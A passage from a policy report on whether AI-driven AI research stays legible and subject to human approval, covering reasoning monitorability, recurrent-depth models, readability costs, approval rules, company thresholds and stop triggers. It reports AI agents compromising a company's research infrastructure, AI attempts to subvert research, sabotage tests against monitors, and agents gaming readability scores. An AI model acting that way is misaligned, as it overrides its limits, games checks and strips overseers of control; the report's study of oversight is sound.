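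Much of this legibility depends on how developers train the model. If they reward it for short or inoffensive reasoning, they may get text that reads better but reflects the actual reasoning less. According to Pachocki, OpenAI tries not to supervise the reasoning itself, and it hid the reasoning of its first such model, o1-preview, from users partly so that nobody would press the company to tidy it up. He says reading a model's reasoning is nevertheless becoming a less reliable method. Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages and tool use, which developers do have to supervise, and they can solve more problems without writing anything.

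### Loops inside the network

An architecture can also remove the need to write. In "recurrent depth", the network runs the same block of layers several times before it produces a token:

h ← F(h), repeated r times.

Here h is the list of numbers the network is working on, and F is everything the block does to it. A block of 20 layers that runs five times gives 100 steps of computation with the weights of only 20 layers. Each pass builds on the one before, but the network writes nothing between passes.

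Models that reason in lists of numbers instead of text keep information that writing would discard. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most about 17 bits, while a list of 5,000 16-bit numbers can hold 80,000 bits, but people can't read the list as they can the token. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*, reports that in some studies such models matched standard ones with 50 to 90 per cent less computing power.

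OpenAI used recurrent depth in part of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said they had limited their use of the technique to keep the model's reasoning legible. Several safety experts told Kahn that they worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network pointed out that investigators had relied heavily on the models' written reasoning to work out what happened in the Hugging Face incident.

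OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, mostly in tests that deliberately pushed the model to misbehave. It also reports that Astra respected safety limits better overall and was flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as often in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. These results don't show how much of the change came from the architecture. Pachocki expected monitoring to get harder for reasons unrelated to recurrent depth. If he is right, a company could avoid loops entirely and still find its models' reasoning harder to read.

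### Who would pay for readability

The price of a readable design varies enormously:

| Design choice | Effect on readability | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary improvements to an old image network | Nearly all neurons in the last layer become interpretable | None apparent |
| A different formula inside the neurons | Share of neurons with a clear meaning rises from 35% to 60% | Little or none |
| Doing without recurrent depth | Long reasoning still has to pass through written text | 2 to 10 times the computation |
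| Weight sparsity | Circuits shrink to about a sixteenth of the size | 100 to 1,000 times the computation |

The figure for recurrent depth holds only if the savings found in studies carry over to leading models, which is uncertain. Companies have little excuse for refusing changes that cost nothing, though someone has to look for them. By contrast, if a dense model costs $100 million to train, an equally able sparse one would cost between $10 billion and $100 billion, so a law requiring weight sparsity would effectively ban leading models.

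If one company gave up recurrent depth while its rivals kept it, it might have to charge several times as much for the same answers, and its customers already complain about their AI bills. It would also lose a commercial advantage, since hidden reasoning, as Kahn notes, makes a model harder for competitors to imitate. Rudin saw the same conflict in 2019 between companies, which profit from selling opaque models, and the people harmed by wrong decisions, who bear much of the loss. Developers do have some reason to want legible models, since they have to investigate when an agent goes wrong, but they need legibility only occasionally and pay for it on every answer.

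Rudin considered two possible rules. The stricter one would ban opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate readable model existed. It would hardly affect language models today, because no readable model is as good. The weaker one would require a company that introduced an opaque model to report how well readable alternatives perform. AI developers could follow this rule fairly cheaply by training small versions of both designs and publishing the difference, so that regulators would at least know how much performance a readable design gives up. Korbak and colleagues similarly suggest that developers consider whether to go ahead with an architecture that makes reasoning harder to monitor, and record their decision when they release the model.

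A stronger requirement would need a definition that an inspector could apply. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has called for an industry standard with technical specifications. One candidate is a cap on the number of consecutive steps a network can perform between written tokens. An inspector could calculate this from the architecture and the settings that control the loops, without interpreting the weights. But a cap wouldn't ensure that the written text reflected the network's actual reasoning, and models are becoming able to do more within the same number of steps. Korbak and colleagues also warn that a firm commitment to today's form of written reasoning could rule out better safety methods. A sensible rule would therefore allow exceptions for developers who could show that another method worked as well.

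A score for readability would be more flexible but easier to game. Gao and colleagues admit that small circuits don't fully capture what people mean by an understandable network. If agents design the next architecture and training rewards them for a high score, they may find networks that score well but that nobody can understand. Agents in Anthropic's experiment on weak supervisors similarly found ways to score well without solving the problem.

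A company could test readability more directly by having its agents submit the ten best designs they find, giving engineers a week with a small trained version of each, and asking them to predict how it will behave on new inputs. It would reject any design whose behaviour the engineers couldn't predict. Rudin argued that when many different models perform about equally well, one of them is likely to be simple, and agents can search through far more designs than engineers could to find it. With two engineers per design, the test would take 20 engineer-weeks, which would cost little compared with a large training run. The week's delay might cost the company more than the engineers' time if a competitor skipped the test.

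## Rules that make development wait for human approval

A company loses less by stopping to check a design if its competitors have to stop too, and only a rule that binds all of them can ensure that. Drug regulation already works this way. A company that wants to sell a new drug has to give trial results to a regulator whose staff can assess them, and it can't sell the drug until the regulator approves it. The rule sets out when approval is needed, what evidence the company must provide, and who judges that evidence, and it gives the regulator the power to block the sale. Most rules and proposals for AI development lack at least one of these four elements.

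### What approval is worth without understanding

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing agreed that people should prevent AI systems from copying or improving themselves unless there is "explicit human approval and assistance". The rule is broad, because it was meant to cover an AI system that builds a new one of similar or greater ability. But they didn't specify who should give the approval or what that person should know.

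Anthropic could plausibly claim to meet this standard already, since people still approve the work that Claude leads. "Assistance" implies more than approval, because people who do part of the work stay familiar with it. On a generous reading, though, a person who starts a training run that agents have prepared would be assisting.

Suppose 5 per cent of proposed changes to a model's training have a serious flaw. If an approver doesn't understand the changes and rejects a tenth of them at random, 5 per cent of the approved changes will still be flawed. If the approver instead catches 60 per cent of the flawed changes and wrongly rejects 10 per cent of the sound ones, that share falls to about 2.3 per cent.

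Approval without understanding still has some value. It slows development to the pace at which people can sign approvals, and it identifies someone who is accountable for the result. It also gives an approver the chance to refuse after a warning from another source, such as a monitor or a worried colleague. Without a warning, the approver has no particular reason to refuse. One remedy would be to require development to stop after a failed comprehension audit.

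### Europe's oversight rule

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while the systems are in use. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it, shut it down, and stay aware of the temptation to rely on it too much.

"High-risk" mostly means uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, credit and policing, along with safety components in certain products. Software that ranks job applicants is high-risk, but an agent that writes a data filter for the next language model isn't, because AI research isn't on the list. The Act also largely exempts research, testing and development before an AI system reaches the market or goes into service.

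That makes sense for most products, since a bad ranking of job applicants harms nobody until an employer uses it. It works less well for AI systems that can cause harm during development, as OpenAI's agents did when they compromised the company's research infrastructure. The Act has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models, whose developers must assess and reduce serious risks, including those from development. The European Commission can also order a model off the market. But a company doesn't need anyone's permission to use one model to build the next.

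Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, if a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as their face, its user generally can't act on the match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. A similar rule for AI development could bar a new model from helping to build its successor until two engineers, each with the authority to refuse, have separately reviewed and approved the model's training. The review would take much longer than comparing two photographs, and both engineers might miss the same problems.

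### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

AI companies' own safety policies, several of which Chan and colleagues summarise, deal with automated research more directly. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for self-improvement if it helps as much as giving each of the company's researchers a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, relative to 2024. Google DeepMind recommends high security for models that could significantly speed up AI development. California requires large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, but they can comply without setting a threshold.

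The most important threshold at the moment is in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic meets it if it has a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it observes or expects a doubling in the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much as two years would have before. In the second case, AI must plausibly be responsible for a substantial part of the doubling, and further acceleration must seem likely if the trend continues.

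On November 10, 2026, in a filing for its planned stock market listing, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, it had published an assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the assessment covered only that model, while the announcement was about where the company's research is heading.

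It makes sense to let expectations trigger a rule, because by the time benchmark scores show faster progress, the research behind them is over. In its first filing, on October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later it added that it had already missed one. But outsiders can't check an expectation unless they see the forecast behind it, and Anthropic didn't disclose which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected from them.

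Meeting the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop anything. In practice, development continues with more monitoring and research. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, which analyzes an earlier version of the policy, says the company commits to pursuing goals in a published safety roadmap. Zinner describes some of the company's plans, such as recording all critical development work and having AI search the records for security threats and for misconduct by people or AI systems. The policy also contains stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't promise to follow alone. Anthropic (2026) calls the policy a voluntary framework.

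### What an outside assessor could see

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the closest thing yet to an independent check on such a threshold. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at the company for eleven weeks. The staff held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work.

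METR estimated that Anthropic's score on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

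A threshold of two falls in the middle of these ranges, so the data don't show whether Anthropic has crossed it. The answer also depends on the baseline. Suppose progress has risen from one unit a year to 1.9, and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase. Progress without AI would then be 1.18 units a year, so AI has made it only about 1.6 times as fast. Anthropic's policy compares current progress both with what the company would expect without much help from AI and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help.

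Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read METR's findings alongside the policy and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and hadn't seen the redacted material. Her estimate of what a doubling implies is more worrying for oversight:

1. Suppose more computing power and better algorithms normally contribute one unit of progress each. To double the total from two units to four without speeding up the growth in computing power, algorithms have to contribute three.
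2. Researchers need computing power for their experiments as well as their own labour. If both matter equally, progress on algorithms is proportional to √(labour × computing power), so tripling it with the same computing power takes nine times the labour.
3. The easiest discoveries run out sooner when research goes faster, so the labour needed keeps growing.

Allowing for uncertainty about the speed-up, Cotra puts the second step at between four and nine times the labour and the current figure at perhaps ten. Her model is very simple, and she says the true figure could be much higher or lower. But if the model is even roughly right, a trigger set for when progress doubles will go off long after AI has changed how researchers work.

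A trigger based on researchers' productivity would go off earlier, but the usual evidence for it is poor. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample and question framing.

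According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version of Anthropic's next risk report, in August, said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic acknowledged that the figure might plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed the threshold. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they hadn't.

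METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence behind them. Anthropic wanted to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". That is a serious concern, but the redactions prevent the public from checking METR's conclusions. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) suggests that Congress should obtain the full report. A regulator with a legal right to the evidence could also read it and keep it confidential, as drug regulators do with trade secrets. METR saw much of the evidence needed to decide whether development should proceed, but it had no power to make Anthropic wait.

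### Proposals to slow development

The journalist Kelsey Piper argues in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan* (2026) that AI companies intend to have less oversight. She writes that OpenAI and Anthropic want AI to do most of the work of building better AI, while people read the results and the AI systems' reports and try to make sure the systems are still on task. She says the companies hope to run so many agents that there isn't enough human attention to do more. As evidence, she cites OpenAI's aim of having an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and its report that the share of research computing power going to internal coding agents rose a hundredfold in six months.

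Piper is right that people will have less attention for each decision if the companies succeed, though the word "plan" is a little unfair, since the companies also intend to use AI monitors and want people to keep the final decisions. A rule that required real understanding before each step would prevent them from automating research as fast as they intend. Anthropic has a commercial reason to resist such a rule unless it applies to everyone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's first filing as a claim that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve recursive self-improvement.

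Many people who develop AI want a way to slow the work down. In July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic is willing to let outside evaluators work inside the company regardless of what others do, but thinks other measures have to apply across the industry.

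Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, sets out a more detailed plan. He opposes a general pause but calls for legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators inside the leading companies, and would let the government block risky training. Companies would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

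A fixed wait slows development proportionally more when development is faster, which is also when people have the least time to keep up. If a company produces a much stronger model every 180 days, a 90-day wait lengthens the cycle to 270 days, 1.5 times as long. If AI shortens the cycle to 30 days, the same wait lengthens it to 120 days, four times as long. These figures assume that all other work stops during the wait. Engineers could continue working with older models, so the real delay would be shorter.

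A company could try to avoid the wait by making many small improvements, none of which produced a "much stronger" model. Ten successive improvements of 10 per cent would make a model about 2.6 times as strong. To prevent this, the rule would have to compare each model with the last one reviewed, not with its immediate predecessor.

Reviewers also have to use the 90-day delay well, because if they only waited for the deadline, the company would release the same model three months later. The proposed pilot of 22 comprehension audits would take about 90 days, so reviewers could learn a good deal in that time about whether a company's staff understood the new model's design.

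The United States has so far chosen voluntary commitments. Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on September 29, 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the internal controls that the auditors might check are due a month later, on January 31, 2027. Hiring an auditor doesn't by itself require a company to wait for the auditor's findings before continuing development.

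In a November 2026 statement from the British Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always remain in control of AI. He warned that AI might soon start improving itself without human direction. Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham has indicated that a British AI law should come after international principles, so companies don't yet have a new legal duty to wait for human approval.

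| Rule or proposal | Trigger | Evidence | Judge | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing statement | AI copies or improves itself | Unspecified | An unspecified person | That person can refuse |
| Article 14 | Use of a high-risk system | The system's output and known limits | Overseers where it is in use | They can override the system or shut it down |
| Anthropic's threshold | Progress doubles, or the company expects it to | Internal data and forecasts | Anthropic, with outside review | Anthropic can stop but doesn't have to |
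| Amodei's plan | A much stronger model is ready to help build the next | Risk assessments and outside tests | Evaluators and government | Government can block risky training |
| US accord | Calendar dates | Audits, with standards to follow | Outside auditors | Voluntary |
| Manchester Compact | Undecided | Disclosures and independent checks | Undecided | Undecided |

Only Amodei's plan has all four parts and applies to development, and no legislature has adopted it.

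### Objections to making companies wait

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026). The worry is that leading companies will shape the rules in ways that keep out competitors, even if they don't intend to. A $20 million assessment would cost 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company with revenue of $20 billion, but 20 per cent for one with revenue of $100 million. Lawmakers could exempt smaller developers, but a newcomer would still face the full cost as it caught up with the leaders. The leaders' staff would also probably help write the tests, because they would know the most about the subject. This objection is a good reason to have independent evaluators and public money for assessments, but a weaker reason to have no rule, because the same companies now set their own thresholds.

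Others fear that waiting would help China. Reuters reported in November, in *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, that the president didn't mind guardrails as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind. If American companies were six months ahead and Chinese companies didn't wait, two full 90-day delays could use up the lead. A government that believed this would want China to accept the same limits first, and would need a way to check that China had done so.

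Some signs suggest that China might be interested. Chinese scientists helped write the Beijing statement. In November 2026, an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that leading models already showed signs of escaping human constraints (*What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*). But the essay falls far short of an agreement to let foreign inspectors into a data centre.

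Antitrust law poses a problem for companies that try to slow down together. For customers, competitors agreeing to improve their products more slowly is much like competitors agreeing to raise prices. In September, the Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted in November for *AI & Antitrust* opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A law that made every company wait would largely avoid the problem, because the companies would be obeying the government rather than making a deal with each other.

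AI researchers have more practical doubts. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025. Twenty of them considered automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Yet they were divided about "red lines", limits that should prompt a major response from developers or governments if an AI system crosses them. They raised three difficulties:

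- A precise limit may not match the danger. A regulator can easily check a benchmark score, but a model could pass the limit and be harmless, or stay below it and be dangerous.
- It would be hard to verify that companies were complying. An AI system that makes ordinary software run faster could count as improving itself, and some researchers thought that enforcement would take unjustifiable surveillance.
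- A limit that comes too early could block useful work, and one that comes too late is useless.

A former employee of a leading AI company called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Events since the interviews support both parts of this description. If a rule had banned AI from writing most of a company's code, Anthropic would have broken it by May 2026 without any obvious catastrophe. But Anthropic also noticed an acceleration in its own research only afterwards, which is a reason not to leave the decision to a company's judgement.

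Almost all the researchers favoured more transparency, such as compulsory reports on how far companies have automated their research. This matters partly because the public may never see the models involved. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models that could do AI research to themselves, and only a fifth expected a public release. The sample wasn't random, and only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, so the exact proportions mean little. Transparency also provides only the evidence for a decision, so somebody still has to be able to act on it.

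### Measurements that could trigger a stop

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measurements that would help outsiders see how automation affects AI progress and the oversight gap. They designed these for tracking, so the right-hand column of this table adds this report's own assessment of how well each would work as a trigger.

| What a company would measure | Value as a trigger |
|---|---|
| AI's scores on tests of research skills | Fair: gives early warning, but tests differ from real research |
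| Performance of AI alone, people alone, and both together | Fair: shows whether people still add anything, but costs a lot |
| Share of deliberate sabotage attempts that oversight catches in tests | Good |
| Deception and other misbehaviour in tests | Fair: models may recognise that they are in a test |
| Fall in the computing power needed for a given performance | Poor: shows progress only after it happens |
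| Staff views on productivity | Poor: subjective |
| AI's role in major decisions | Fair: relevant, but relies on self-reports |
| How researchers divide their time | Poor: time spent reviewing doesn't guarantee attention |
| Defects in AI's work, by level of review | Fair: measures the oversight gap directly, but late |
| AI's attempts to subvert real research | Good for severe cases |
| Number, seniority and performance of researchers | Poor: changes for many reasons |
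| Division of computing power between activities | Poor: also depends on the market |
| Computing's share of research spending | Poor: also depends on prices |
| Actions that AI may take without human approval | Good |

Financial figures are easy to collect but hard to interpret. If a company spends $8 billion of a $10 billion research budget on computing, computing's share is 80 per cent. If the price of computing then rises by half, the same computing costs $12 billion out of $14 billion, and the share rises to 86 per cent although AI is doing no more of the work. Such a figure could be a reason to ask the company questions, but it would be unfair to halt its research because of it.

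A severe subversion attempt is a much better reason to stop, and a rule could require every company to halt training after one, as OpenAI did in July 2026. But a rule that counted incidents would punish companies for looking. Suppose one company finds 20 attempts in a year and another finds 45. If tests with deliberate sabotage show that the first company's monitors catch 20 per cent of attempts and the second's catch 90 per cent, the likely totals are

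20 ÷ 0.2 = 100 and 45 ÷ 0.9 = 50.

The company with fewer reported incidents probably has twice as many as the other. A regulator could therefore set a minimum detection rate and require a company to stop expanding its use of agents until its monitors reach that rate. Real attempts may be harder to catch than the ones in tests, so even the corrected totals could be too low.

Some of the most useful figures are also commercially sensitive. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect them confidentially, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. Totals would help with planning, but a binding rule would need figures from each company to determine which ones have to stop. Companies would produce most of these figures themselves and might understate how much they had automated, so independent organisations would have to check them and would need the kind of access METR had.

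Gradual measures, such as the share of tasks automated, could also miss the most important change. Suppose AI does 99 of the 100 tasks in a research project and people do only one, choosing the direction. When AI takes over that task, the automated share rises by just one percentage point, but the project no longer has to wait for people and could suddenly go much faster.

A company that wants AI agents to choose and launch large training runs on their own has to give them permission first. A list of what its AI systems may do without human approval would show this change before it took effect, and a law could require the company to get a regulator's consent before making it. Inspectors could compare the list with the company's software settings, which are rules of a kind that suits machine-verified proof. They would also have to check how approval works in practice, because the list would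 still show a person in charge even if an engineer approved every training run within seconds of the agent's request.
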